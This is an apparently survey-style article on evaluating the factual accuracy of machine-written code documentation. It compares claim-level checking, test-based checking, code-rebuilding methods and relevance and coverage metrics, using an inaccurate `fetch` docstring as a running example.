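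This also makes the unmatched share a doubtful way to compare models. Granite-20B had the highest share and Llama 3 70B the lowest, which Maharaj and colleagues took as a sign of how closely each model follows the code. But a model that explains more background, or describes code in ordinary words, could have a high share without making more false claims.

The judging model can also make the same mistake as the writing model. When a method called a function or library that the input did not define, several of the smaller judges often accepted a false description of it. They inferred what it did from its name, as Granite-20B had done with `getJobID()`. The human annotators also found these cases ambiguous, because the code they were given did not show what the function or library did.

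Suppose the `fetch` docstring said "`get` follows redirects". The name `get` is in the code, so the sentence would pass the matching step. Many functions called `get` do follow redirects, so a judge given only `fetch` might well label the sentence correct. Bae and colleagues criticize ETF for relying on the judge's existing knowledge instead of supplying the code that a method depends on. If the prompt included the source of `get`, the judge could look there for the answer.

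## How is a document checked claim by claim?

"Waits longer after each failure" contains no name from the code, so ETF, which starts from names, never judges it. A checker can close this gap by starting from the document's claims. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Split the document into claims.
2. Find the code that bears on each claim.
3. Compare the claim with that code and give a verdict.
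4. Combine the verdicts into a score for the document.

A mistake at any step can change the final score, even if the other steps work perfectly.

### Counting facts in biographies

This way of counting comes from research on ordinary text. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) checked short biographies written by language models against Wikipedia. It counted *atomic facts*, short sentences that each convey one piece of information, because a full sentence can be partly true and so is often too large a unit. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts.

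For a text *y*, the score is

f(*y*) = atomic facts in *y* that the knowledge source supports ÷ all atomic facts in *y*.

A model's FActScore is the average of f(*y*) over the texts it writes, excluding prompts it declines to answer. It measures claim precision, but against Wikipedia instead of the code. When people checked the claims, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%.

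Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. It retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a language model whether each fact is true. For each of the three models tested, the best variant came within two percentage points of the human score. But this compares only totals, where mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately, but it mostly erred by accepting unsupported ones, which made its totals too high. A judge based on the smaller LLaMA model erred in both directions and got closer to the human total for two of the three models. Accurate totals may be enough for comparing models, but a developer who wants to know which line of a docstring to fix needs correct individual verdicts.

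### Evidence in a repository

FActScore assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia meet these conditions reasonably well, but software documentation often doesn't. People can disagree about whether the source supports the claim that `fetch` was written for a nightly sync job. The false claim about `ConnectionError` can break a caller's error handling, while a vague description of `url` would do little harm. A repository can also contain a stale comment, a README and a test that all contradict the function.

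Evidence about code is also harder to find. A Wikipedia article usually states a fact in words similar to the claim, so a text search can locate it. To find out whether `fetch` slows down, a checker has to read its loop and `get` and notice that neither contains a delay, which a search for "wait" won't show. For other claims, the evidence may be in a configuration file that sets a default, or in a test that shows what happens on failure.

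*Dude* (2026) describes a system that compares research papers with their code. For each claim, its agent looks for a likely location in the code and uses it only as a starting point for tracing function calls, class definitions, configuration and dependencies. Its verdicts are "matched", "partial", "mismatch" and "unfound", which distinguish missing code from code that contradicts the paper. *When CONTRIBUTING Files Fall Short* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. Its tool applies fixed rules to contributor guides and checks only claims that the repository can settle, such as file paths, issue labels and runtime versions, so a passage labelled "supported" may still contain unchecked statements.

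### The `fetch` docstring, step by step

The claim precision of a docstring can depend on how it is split into claims. Split into seven claims, the `fetch` docstring scores 2 in 7, or 29%, but other splits are just as defensible. The docstring describes `retries` as the number of further attempts, "three by default". A finer split would separate the default value, which is correct, from the meaning, which is wrong, and raise the score to 3 in 8 (38%). A coarser split might instead merge the return value and the exception into one claim about how the function ends. That whole claim would fail because half of it is false, lowering the score to 1 in 6 (17%).

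Splitting too finely can also turn a false claim into a true one. Without the condition that every response is unsuccessful, the `ConnectionError` claim becomes only that `fetch` raises this error, which could be true if `get` raises it when the network is down.

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, try to avoid both problems by attaching conditions to the main statement but scoring each part separately. A wrong condition then loses one point instead of making the whole claim count as false, and the judge still sees the condition. On 157 biographies, with the largest Qwen model they tested, the scores differed from human ones by an average of 0.082, compared with 0.085 and 0.090 for two other ways of splitting. The gain is small, but it could be larger for documentation, where many false claims are true under some condition, like the one about Helm 4's default. *DecMetrics* (2025)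 proposes testing the split itself by having a model estimate whether the pieces together still imply the original text. A split that dropped the condition on `ConnectionError` should score poorly on this test.

In the next step, the checker may retrieve the wrong function if the repository has several called `get`. If it retrieves one that pauses for longer after each failure, the claim about longer waits looks supported and the score rises to 3 in 7 (43%), even though the judge correctly compared the claim with the code it received.

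If the judge can only answer yes or no, it can't accurately classify the claim about the nightly sync job. A "yes" raises the score to 43%, while a "no" leaves it at 29% but records the claim as if the code had shown it to be false. FActScore's "not supported" label has the same weakness, because it covers both facts that Wikipedia contradicts and facts that it doesn't mention. When Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts, they put seven in a category where often the only sign of an error was that the page didn't mention the fact.

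### Judging sentences with the called code in view

ReFEree, the method that Bae and colleagues built for code summaries, needs no human-written summary for comparison. It splits a summary into sentences, not atomic facts. To find evidence, it parses the project into a graph of functions, classes and variables, then retrieves the definitions of those that the code uses directly. For outside libraries it consults their documentation. GPT-4.1-mini then checks each sentence for four types of error: a wrong name, a wrong type, wrong functionality, and content that is irrelevant or unverifiable. The score is

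checks without an error ÷ (number of sentences × 4).

The seven lines of the `fetch` docstring would need 28 checks. If each of the five unsupported lines fails one check, the score is 23 in 28, or 82%, although claim precision is only 29%. A line can fail several checks, which would lower the score. For example, `timeout` might count as both a wrong name and wrong functionality. A summary with exactly one type of error in every sentence would still score 75%. The score can help rank summaries, but it doesn't measure the share of sentences that are true.

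Bae and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings of 2,055 summaries on a five-point scale. The table shows the average of three standard correlation coefficients, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

| Method | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, word overlap with a human-written summary | 0.037 | 0.172 |
| FActScore, adapted to code | 0.391 | 0.355 |
| G-Eval, one rating by a model for the whole summary | 0.400 | 0.406 |
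| G-Eval with the retrieved definitions | 0.418 | 0.463 |
| ReFEree without the retrieved definitions | 0.404 | 0.438 |
| ReFEree | 0.459 | 0.480 |

Atomic facts did no better than a single rating, so finer splitting alone does not help much. The retrieved definitions improved both G-Eval and ReFEree. When both had them, ReFEree's lead was 0.041 for Python and 0.017 for Java, much smaller than the paper's abstract suggests with its 15% to 18% improvement. More context did not always help, since ReFEree's correlation for Python fell slightly, to 0.448, when it also retrieved the definitions that the first set depends on.

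On the individual checks, ReFEree agreed with the labels about 93% of the time. The overall correlation is much lower, probably partly because the human ratings took account of how badly an error would mislead a reader, while ReFEree counts every error equally. The 93% may be too high, because people made the labels by editing proposals from ChatGPT, which had instructions much like those of ReFEree's judge. A comparison with labels that people wrote from scratch found 89.5% agreement, but it seems to have covered only the five-point ratings.

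ReFEree's judgements of functionality were wrong 2.6% of the time for code with no dependencies and 10.6% of the time for code with more than ten, which a reader would also find hard to check.

### A check before a document is stored

MemDocAgent, the system in *Remember Your Trace*, checks each draft before storing it. A draft that fails goes back to the agent, which can revise it twice. The verification score is

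½ × self-evaluation + ½ × (1 − conflict rate),

and a draft needs about 0.9 to pass. For the self-evaluation, the agent that wrote the draft marks it for consistency with the code, completeness and helpfulness, and the system averages the three marks. For the conflict rate, a language model splits the draft into atomic claims, and the verifier keeps those that mention a component with a trusted document. A smaller model then tests whether any of the trusted documents implies the claim. If none does, the claim counts as a conflict.

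The conflict rate compares the draft with other documents, not with the code. Consistency with the code is one of three marks in the other half of the score, so it makes up only a sixth of the total.

The `fetch` docstring never mentions `get`, so the conflict check would have no claims to test and would give it full marks. Suppose the agent also gives it full marks for completeness and helpfulness, and a consistency mark of 2/7, equal to its claim precision. The verification score is then 0.88, just below the threshold. If one more claim were true, the score would be 0.905, and the docstring would pass with four unsupported claims. The real system may be stricter than this formula, since in one log in the paper, the score for a function with nothing to compare seems to come from the self-evaluation alone.

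The verifier can also reject true statements, because it reports a conflict when no related document confirms a claim. In one log, a draft described PySnooper, a Python debugging tool, as a library without command-line commands. The verifier reported a conflict with a document stating that PySnooper provides code tracing and variable inspection, although both statements can be true. Of 29 documents that never passed, 18 were accurate but worded differently from a related document.

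Despite these weaknesses, the verifier mostly agreed with people. Three of the paper's authors labelled 50 documents as pass or fail, and against these labels the verifier had a precision of 0.967 and a recall of 0.935. If "pass" is the positive result, the verifier passed 30 documents, including one that the authors had failed, and rejected two that they had passed. On that reading, only 19 documents deserved to fail, too few to estimate reliably how often the verifier passes a bad one. The labels also apply to whole documents, so they do not measure how well the verifier judges single claims.

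The conflict check seems to improve the documents. When the researchers removed it from the version that used Qwen3-Coder, the system's truthfulness score fell from 0.916 to 0.781. A different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the documents by comparing them with the source code.

### Marking the false words

A checker can also mark the exact stretch of text, or *span*, that is wrong. Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this in *Beyond Document Grounding*, covering code, developer tool output, README files and other documents. They fine-tuned a small 2-billion-parameter model, LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B, to return the unsupported spans in an answer. In an answer containing `torch.cuda.set_active_device(gpu)`, for example, only `set_active_device` is wrong, because no such method exists.

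The code part of the benchmark uses real GitHub issues and their fixes. The detector receives a request, the relevant source files and a proposed answer. Correct answers often call helpers or libraries that those files do not define. Kovács and colleagues added the missing definitions and library signatures because a correct name could otherwise look invented.

They then compared the detector with two much larger models not trained for the task. The first three columns of figures are based on counts of characters. In the last column, an answer counts as flagged if the detector marked any part of it.

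| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1, characters | F1, whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B | 0.596 | 0.609 | 0.602 | 0.835 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra (550B) | 0.132 | 0.589 | 0.216 | 0.700 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.135 | 0.501 | 0.212 | 0.691 |

Nemotron found almost as much of the false text as the trained detector, but most of the text it marked as false was correct. Its F1 score of 0.700 for whole answers is only slightly above the 0.67 that a program would get by flagging every answer, since half of the answers contain an error.

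The untrained models often marked correct new code as unsupported because it was not yet in the repository. A docstring describes code that already exists, so this mistake should be less common in documentation. On answers to questions about README files, the trained detector scored 0.866 and gpt-oss-120b scored 0.666, a much smaller gap. The scores of 0.602 and 0.216 are therefore better evidence about reviewing code changes than about checking documentation.

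### Three scores in different units

| Method | What it judges | Errors in the test | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFEree | Sentences, combined into a score per summary | Deliberate | Correlation of 0.459 (Python) and 0.480 (Java) |
| MemDocAgent's verifier | Whole documents | Natural | Precision 0.967, recall 0.935 |
| LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B | Characters in code answers | Deliberate | F1 of 0.602 |

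The reported scores don't show that MemDocAgent has the best checker or ReFEree the worst, because a correlation and an F1 score measure different things. Even two F1 scores are not comparable if one is computed over documents and the other over characters. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, scored the same prediction against labels for characters, words, entities and sentences, and the results ranged from 0.27 to 1.00.

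For example, suppose a detector marks only the word `timeout` (7 characters) in the `fetch` docstring, while the reference label covers the whole line, "timeout: Time limit for each request." (37 characters). Precision is 1, but recall is 7/37, so F1 is 0.32. If scoring were by line instead of by character, F1 would be 1.

People also disagree on such boundaries. In a test set of 154 texts with several annotators each, Belikova and Rykov compared each annotator's spans with what most of the others had marked. The average character-level F1 was 0.653. A detector that did as well as a person would therefore get a middling score on that test.

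### Injected and natural errors

Benchmarks with deliberate errors avoid the disagreement about boundaries because the researchers know exactly what they changed. Kovács and colleagues had the model Gemma 4 31B propose a small replacement in a correct answer, then used a program to apply it and record its position. About half of the attempts on code failed automatic checks, for example because the "invented" name already existed. Bae and colleagues instead asked ChatGPT to write summaries with at least one false sentence.

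Researchers use deliberate errors mainly because natural ones are hard to collect. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) describes natural errors as infrequent, unpredictable, different from model to model and costly to label. Bae and colleagues found that natural errors were unevenly spread across their four types, which made it hard to test a checker on each type.

But a detector may learn to recognize how researchers made the errors. In the code benchmark, the correct answers come from the developers' own fixes, while a model wrote the false replacements. A detector could therefore score well partly by recognizing model-written text, which would not help with a docstring written entirely by a model. Nobody has shown that LettuceDetect does this, but *Lost in Speech* (2026) found a similar effect in detectors of false news. When a model rewrote truthful articles without changing the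 facts, the share that one detector flagged rose from 35% to 100%. A second detector was much less affected, so the effect is not inevitable.

Tests in other fields give mixed results on whether detectors of injected errors also find natural ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) reports that a detector trained only on injected errors found all 20 genuine ones in a set of 1,161 scientific peer reviews, but with a false-alarm rate of 22.1%. That would mean about 250 false alarms if the rate applies to whole reviews. In *GridAnchor* (2026), a study of AI agents that control energy systems, the main detector scored 0.846 out of 1 on injected errors and errors that spread from them, but 0.457 when natural errors were also counted. The best competing detector fell from 0.837 to 0.489. Errors were more common in the second test, which would normally raise this type of score, so the natural errors were probably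 much harder to detect.

Bae and colleagues tested ReFEree on 183 docstrings written by people. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.304, compared with 0.459 on the Python summaries with deliberate errors. However, the docstrings' ratings averaged 4.94 out of 5, which left little variation for any method to match, so the lower correlation does not show that ReFEree is worse at finding natural errors.

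A fair comparison would run all these checkers on the same generated documents, with natural errors and a human verdict on every claim. CodeSumEval, the dataset that Maharaj and colleagues used to test ETF, comes closest. Its errors are all natural, but its labels are for code entities rather than claims. Such datasets are rare because labelling is slow. At half an hour or more per summary, labelling all 411 summaries in CodeSumEval once would take experts over 200 hours. ReFEree checks a summary in about ten seconds for less than half a cent, but researchers still need human labels to measure how often it is wrong.

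## Can a claim be tested by running the code?

Running `fetch` with a version of `get` that always fails shows how many attempts it makes, with no need to follow the loop. Kang and colleagues built a checker for code comments on this idea, which they call *document testing*. It has four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 reads the comment and the method's signature, and lists the promised behaviour as properties of the form "when X, then Y".
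2. The model writes three tests for each property. It sees the class name, the constructors and some existing tests as examples, but not the method's body, because it might then test what the code does instead of what the comment claims.
3. A program adds the tests to the project and runs them.
4. The program scores the comment from the passes and failures, ignoring tests that do not compile.

One property in the `fetch` docstring is "when every response is unsuccessful, then `fetch` raises `ConnectionError`". A model might write this test for it, where `client` is the file that contains `fetch`:

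```python
def test_every_response_unsuccessful():
    with patch("client.get", return_value=Mock(ok=False)):
        with pytest.raises(ConnectionError):
            fetch("any-address")
```

The first line of the body replaces `get` with a stand-in whose responses are never OK. `fetch` then returns `None` without raising an error, so the test fails. We can identify the false claim from the property that the test came from.

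A less careful test could pass by accident. A model that was not given the body of `fetch` may have no information about `get`, so its test might request an address that does not exist. If `get` itself then raises a `ConnectionError`, the test passes and the false claim appears to be true.

A Python test of the invented `timeout` would fail, but Kang and colleagues worked with Java, where a call with an extra argument does not compile. Their program would discard that test, so the invented parameter would not affect the score.

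### From test results to a score

Some tests are wrong, so one failure does not prove that a comment is inaccurate. Kang and colleagues assume only that a test is more likely to pass if the comment is accurate (probability *p₁*) than if it is inaccurate (probability *p₂*).

The odds that a comment is accurate are the probability that it is accurate divided by the probability that it is not. By Bayes' rule, each pass multiplies these odds by *p₁*/*p₂*, and each failure multiplies them by (1 − *p₁*)/(1 − *p₂*). If the tests are independent, then after *a* passes and *b* failures

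odds = starting odds × (*p₁*/*p₂*)ᵃ × ((1 − *p₁*)/(1 − *p₂*))ᵇ.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The starting odds are the same for every comment, so they do not affect the ranking and can be dropped. Dividing what remains by log(*p₁*/*p₂*), which is positive, gives

score = *a* − *w* × *b*, where *w* = log((1 − *p₂*)/(1 − *p₁*)) ÷ log(*p₁*/*p₂*).

Suppose that *p₁* is 0.8 and *p₂* is 0.5. Each pass multiplies the odds by 1.6 and each failure by 0.4, so *w* is 0.916/0.470, or about 1.95. One failure therefore cancels about two passes (1.6 × 1.6 × 0.4 is 1.02). The paper prints the fraction for *w* upside down, which would give 0.51 here and make a failure count about half as much as a pass. The error does not affect the results, because Kang and colleagues never calculated *w* from the formula. They tried values from 0.01 to 100 and found that those above 10 worked best.

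The best value is so high because one false statement is enough to make a comment inaccurate. If every test works as intended, a long docstring with ten true properties and the false one about `ConnectionError` would get 30 passes and 3 failures. A short docstring with two true properties would get 6 passes and no failures. With a *w* of 1.95, the long docstring scores about 24 and the short one 6, so the inaccurate docstring ranks higher. The order reverses only when *w* exceeds 8.

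The formula misses this because it gives every test of an inaccurate comment the same chance of failing. But the three tests of a false property tend to fail together, while tests of the true properties pass and provide no evidence about the false one. With a very high *w*, the score depends mostly on the number of failures, and passes only break ties. A very high *w* also has a drawback, because a longer comment leads to more tests, and any of them could be faulty.

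### How well document testing works

Kang and colleagues tried the method on the 141 GPT-3.5 comments they could label unambiguously. For the main results, they excluded comments whose only errors were about something other than the code's behaviour, such as the developer's intention.

Document testing reached an ROC-AUC of 0.67 at best. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen accurate comment scores higher than a randomly chosen inaccurate one, so a perfect method would reach 1 and random guessing would reach 0.5.

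Rejecting every comment below a certain score removed 46% of the inaccurate comments and kept 72% of the accurate ones. If a third of the comments are inaccurate, this lowers that share to about 27%, but more than half of the rejected comments are accurate. The method is therefore too weak to filter comments automatically, though it could help a reviewer decide which to read first.

Nine existing methods did worse on the same 141 comments. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large between accurate and inaccurate comments if the method's output were unrelated to accuracy. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

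| Approach | Methods | p-values |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained to detect inconsistent comments | Deep-JIT, DocChecker | 0.21, 0.74 |
| Asking GPT-3.5 whether code and comment agree | Directly, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.25, 0.17 |
| Similarity to the developer's comment | BLEU, SentenceBERT | 0.39, 0.18 |
| Similarity to the code | CodeT5, CodeBERT | 0.67, 0.25 |
| Detecting wrong answers in chats about software | CID | 0.75 |

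BLEU counts the word sequences that two texts share, which is a poor measure of whether a text is true. If a developer had written "Returns None if every response is unsuccessful", the false sentence "Raises ConnectionError if every response is unsuccessful" would share five of its seven words with the developer's.

With only 141 comments, the comparison could have missed a weak relationship. Document testing has a p-value below 10⁻⁹, but this probably pools five runs on the same comments, and those runs are not independent. Its performance on StarCoder's comments, with an ROC-AUC of 0.63, is stronger evidence that it works. CodeBERT looked promising on GPT-3.5's comments but scored only 0.35 on StarCoder's, which is worse than guessing.

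### When the test is wrong

Two of the failures that Kang and colleagues examined came from accurate comments. In one, the test needed a CSV file that did not exist, so almost every test of that comment failed. In the other, the comment said only that a method was deprecated and might disappear in a future version. GPT-3.5, acting as the checker, hallucinated the claim that calling the method has no effect, and the test failed because the method still worked.

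Newer models still write wrong tests. *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return* (2026) examined 54 model-written programs that passed an expanded set of standard tests but failed tests that the model had written alongside them. Code known to be correct also failed the model's tests in 53 of the 54 cases. One test expected a median of 15 for six numbers whose middle values were 6 and 10, although the median is 8. These cases do not show how often generated tests are wrong, because the study selected programs that had already passed the standard tests. Some of the failures may also have had other causes, such as a test relying on a helper that the correct code lacks.

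A test can also depend more on patterns the model has learned than on the document. Hossain, Dwyer and Tasnim (2026), in *Documentation vs. Code Patterns*, studied three systems that predict whether a Java test should expect an exception. When they deleted the `@throws` entries, which describe when a method raises an exception, accuracy fell by at most 0.54 percentage points, even among methods that had such entries. One system often changed its prediction when the researchers replaced three or four pieces of the input, frequently line breaks. These were small fine-tuned models that could see the method's code, so a large current model working from the docstring alone may behave differently.

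Researchers could check this with the `ConnectionError` claim by generating the tests twice, with and without the docstring's "Raises" section. If both sets of tests check for a `ConnectionError`, that check probably reflects how network functions usually behave, and its result is weak evidence about the docstring.

Kang and colleagues hope that developers will trust the method because they can read the failing test and confirm the error. But the programmers Kaufman and colleagues tested did no better than guessing on incorrect assertions. A failing test with a convincing explanation could lead a developer to wrongly change a true sentence.

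### A second program as a check

*CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to catch wrong tests. The tool generates tests from the documentation, as Kang and colleagues do, and runs them on the existing code. If any fail, a model writes a new version of the method from the documentation alone, and the tool runs the same tests on that version. It reports an inconsistency only if at least one test fails on the original and passes on the new version, and no test does the reverse.

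For `fetch`, the new version would presumably raise a `ConnectionError`, as documented. The test for that error would fail on the original and pass on the new version, so CASCADE would report the docstring. The two faulty tests from Kang and colleagues would probably fail on both versions, since a new version would not create the missing CSV file or make a deprecated method stop working. CASCADE would then ignore them.

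Kiecker and colleagues tested the tool on 71 Java methods whose developers had later corrected the documentation, and on the 71 corrected versions. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini.

| When the tool reports an inconsistency | Real inconsistencies found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any test fails on the original | 41 | 27 |
| A test fails on the original and passes on the new version | 17 | 3 |
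| The same, and no test does the reverse | 15 | 2 |

The method in the first row resembles document testing without the score. It catches somewhat more errors than the threshold of Kang and colleagues but wrongly rejects somewhat more correct documentation, so using a newer model brought no obvious large improvement in accuracy. The comparison is loose because developers wrote this documentation themselves, and its errors may be subtler. The second program removed nearly all the false alarms, but the tool then missed about four in five real errors. It missed many of them because the tests did not compile or did not cover the relevant case.

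False alarms become a larger share of the reports when errors are rare. With one faulty method in ten, 39% of CASCADE's reports were right, compared with 88% in the balanced test. On 7,756 functions in nine real projects, mostly with an older model, the tool made 74 reports, and 30 were right. Kiecker and colleagues considered 13 of those 30 serious enough to send to maintainers, who have since fixed 10.

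Sometimes the code was wrong, as it may be with `retries`. Bogus, a library that generates random test data, is supposed to return whole numbers from any range the caller chooses, but a rounding error made it crash for some ranges of very large numbers.

Results from simply asking a model whether code and documentation agree have improved less than one might expect. On the balanced test, GPT-4.1 mini was right in only 53% to 59% of the cases it flagged, and its answers depended on whether it was asked about consistency or inconsistency. Careful filtering can help a great deal, though, even without running any code. When Xu and colleagues had their tool discard complaints about missing detail, the share of functions it flagged fell from 98% to 14%, and its F1 score rose from 0.22 to 0.77.

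### Starting from what the code does

A checker can also work in the opposite direction, from the code's behaviour to the documentation. *METAMON* (Lee, An and Yoo, 2025) uses EvoSuite, an automatic test generator, to run a method and record its output. GPT-3.5 then compares the recorded behaviour with the documentation and labels the behaviour correct, incorrect or undecidable. The test's expected value comes from an actual run, so it matches what the code did.

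For `fetch`, such a tool might record that the function returns `None` after a series of unsuccessful responses. The model would then only have to detect the mismatch with the docstring, which describes an error instead. However, EvoSuite does not use the documentation, so its tests may never cover the situation that a false claim describes.

Lee and colleagues also ask the model the opposite question about each recorded result. If the model accepts that a method returns `None`, it should reject a test asserting that it does not. They ask both questions five times and combine the answers. In a balanced set of 9,482 cases, with errors created by altering the code, the tool flagged 48% of the inconsistent cases, and 72% of its flags were correct. It confidently accepted 21 inconsistencies, 16 of them because the model reasoned poorly, for example by treating one half as less than one third.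 GPT-4 did better on cases of this kind, but its average score was only slightly closer to the correct answer than a neutral score would be.

### Rebuilding the function from its docstring

A docstring can pass all its tests and still leave out most of what a function does. Eghbali, Liu and Pradel use a stricter standard in *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence*. They call a docstring *equivalent* to a function if a given model can recreate the function from the docstring, the signature and the rest of the file.

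Their tool, Documentary, searches for such docstrings in a loop. A model writes the function's body from the current docstring and compares it with the original. If the two behave differently, the model lists the differences and revises the docstring, up to five times by default. It then tries one last time to remove statements that match nothing in the code. It also keeps the docstring no longer than the function.

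Documentary does not run any code. The same model writes the new version and judges whether it is equivalent, so a weakness in the model can affect both steps. Eghbali and colleagues ran the projects' own tests only afterwards, to evaluate the results. With GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, the new code gave the same test results as the original for 127 of 238 Python functions (53.4%), compared with 81 (34.0%) for docstrings that the model wrote in a single step. When Documentary classified a docstring as equivalent, the tests confirmed this 66.4% of the time, although another passage in the paper gives 88.9%.

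The docstrings also helped the model predict test results without seeing the function's code. The researchers removed the expected values from 480 assertions and asked the model to fill them in.

| Docstring given to the model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The original | 280 (58.3%) |
| Generated in one step | 337 (70.2%) |
| Documentary | 356 (74.2%) |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of 12.8% to 24.5%, which does not match these counts. By these counts, the gain is 15.9 percentage points over the original docstrings but only 4 points over those generated in a single step. The smaller gain may understate what a successful docstring adds, because the researchers used the one-step version wherever Documentary failed to find an equivalent docstring.

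### False statements that survive

A false statement can pass Documentary's check if it does not change the code that a model writes from it. One of the paper's examples contains a doubtful claim of this kind, in the docstring for a function that reads a list of websites whose pages may use a server's data. If nobody has set the list, the function passes an empty one to another class. The docstring passed the check and says that the list "defaults to an empty tuple, allowing all origins". The default is correct and is enough to rebuild the function, but the function does not show what the other class does with an empty list. An empty list of permitted sites would more naturally mean that none are permitted. A developer who believed the docstring could misjudge the server's security.

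The claim that `fetch` was written for a nightly sync job would also pass the test, because the loop would look the same without it. The claim about `ConnectionError` is more likely to fail, because a model that follows it would add a line that raises the error. But the model's input also includes the rest of the file, so if a caller of `fetch` checks for `None`, the model might write the correct code despite the docstring.

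The judge can miss differences too. It is prompted to ignore "all implicit errors and exceptions" so that it does not reject a docstring over inputs the function was never meant to handle. A false statement about an error that `get` raises could therefore pass. Running the tests afterwards would not always expose it, because the tests only had to cover half of each function.

A docstring can be true even if code rebuilt from it fails its tests. Arman and Molybog had a model describe eleven Python files and rebuild each one from its description. The rebuilt files passed an average of 32% of the original tests. Some descriptions left out an exact output text or a necessary import. Some of the new files contained programming errors that stopped every test from running, so a file could score zero even if its description was true.

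### Claims that tests cannot settle

Some code is hard to run on its own. A test of `fetch` needs a replacement for `get`, and other functions may need a database, a paid service or particular hardware. Someone has to set up that environment, and if a replacement behaves differently from the original, the test can give the wrong result. An agent that can install software and repair its own tests might overcome much of this. However, the versions of document testing, CASCADE, METAMON and Documentary described here used models much weaker than the current best, so their results do not show how well a stronger model would do.

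A proof can cover every input, while a test covers only a few. *Clover* (2023) uses GPT-4 to rebuild code, a docstring and formal annotations from one another, then checks whether the results match. The annotations state in a machine-readable language what the code must do. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) generates documentation from computer-proved properties of a function. It also assesses whether each sentence describes something specific to that function, since a true sentence can be too general to inform the reader. Both methods need formal statements about the code, which most software does not have.

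Tests and proofs cannot show why someone wrote the code, so running `fetch` repeatedly cannot settle the claim about the nightly sync job.

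## How can a false document score well on relevance and coverage?

Checking every claim requires an expert or a judge model with access to the right code, and running the code requires a working environment. Relevance and coverage are usually easier to score because nobody has to compare the document's claims with the software's behavior. The `fetch` docstring scores well on both because it stays on topic and has an entry under each heading a reader would expect, even though the code contradicts four of its seven claims.

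### Relevance: from the answer back to the question

Ragas is a set of measures for systems that look up documents and answer questions from them, such as a help assistant for a software product. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, estimated *answer relevance* by working backwards. A language model reads the answer and writes several questions that it could be answering. An embedding model then turns each of these questions, and the one the user really asked, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of two such lists *a* and *b* is

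sim(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|),

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. For a user's question *q* and reconstructed questions *q₁* to *qₙ*, the score is the average similarity:

answer relevance = (sim(*q*, *q₁*) + … + sim(*q*, *qₙ*)) ÷ *n*.

Ragas' documentation page *Response Relevancy* sets *n* to 3 by default and states that the metric works "without evaluating factual accuracy". In its example, the user asks when the first Super Bowl was, and the answer "The first superbowl was held on Jan 15, 1967" scores 0.92. If the answer gave the year as 1977, a model would presumably reconstruct much the same questions, so the score would hardly change. An incomplete answer does score lower. If someone asks where France is and what its capital is, an answer that gives only the location leads to questions about location alone.

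Suppose a developer asks what `fetch` does if every response is unsuccessful. One answer is that it raises `ConnectionError` in this case, and another is that it returns `None`. A model could reconstruct the developer's question from either answer, so the false one can score as well on relevance as the true one.

Admitting uncertainty can score worse than guessing. AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy* describes a separate implementation of the same metric that sets the score to 0 if a model flags every reconstruction as noncommittal. An assistant that replies "the code shown does not settle this" would therefore score 0, while a confident guess could score close to 1. Kalai and colleagues found the same incentive in exams that give no credit for "I don't know". A docstring with one cautious sentence would probably escape the penalty, because the rest of it gives a definite answer.

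To test the relevance metric, Es and colleagues took 50 Wikipedia pages and had ChatGPT write one question about each. For each question, people chose the more relevant of two answers, one of which ChatGPT had been told to make incomplete. The metric matched their choice in 78% of cases. Asking ChatGPT to rate each answer from 0 to 10 matched it in 52%, which is close to chance. The answers in each pair were meant to differ in completeness, so the test did not measure how the metric scores a complete but false answer.

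Es and colleagues measured truth separately as *faithfulness*, the share of an answer's statements that the retrieved text supports. This is claim precision with the retrieved text as the evidence, and it agreed with people's choices 95% of the time. A developer who looks at both the relevance and faithfulness scores would notice a relevant but unfaithful answer, as long as the retrieved text is correct. But developers can easily adopt one metric without the other. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, for example, lists response relevancy as a separate metric.

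### Coverage: sections, topics and supported text

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of functions that have a docstring. The Coatless Professor's *CQ008* describes a check of this kind for Python packages, which passes a package if at least 80% of its public functions, classes and methods have a docstring.

Yang and colleagues, who built DocAgent, went further and looked at what each docstring contains. Their program parses the code to decide which sections a docstring needs. A function without parameters, for instance, needs no "Args" section. The program then searches the docstring for the required sections and computes

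completeness = required sections present ÷ required sections.

`fetch` takes parameters and returns a value, so its docstring needs a summary, a section on parameters and one on the return value. It has all three, so it scores 3 of 3. (A checker that also required a usage example would give it 3 of 4.) The false "Raises" section doesn't affect the score, because `fetch` contains no `raise` statement and so doesn't need that section, and the formula deducts nothing for extra sections. Correcting every false line in the docstring would not change the score.

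For whole wikis, *CodeWiki* introduced a benchmark called CodeWikiBench that scores coverage with a rubric. Language models read a project's official documentation and turn it into a tree of topics, with specific requirements at the lowest level. Three judge models search the generated wiki for each requirement and vote yes or no, and the requirement's score is the average vote. The score of a topic *n* is then the weighted average of the items *c* below it:

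*S*(*n*) = Σ *w*(*c*) × *S*(*c*) ÷ Σ *w*(*c*).

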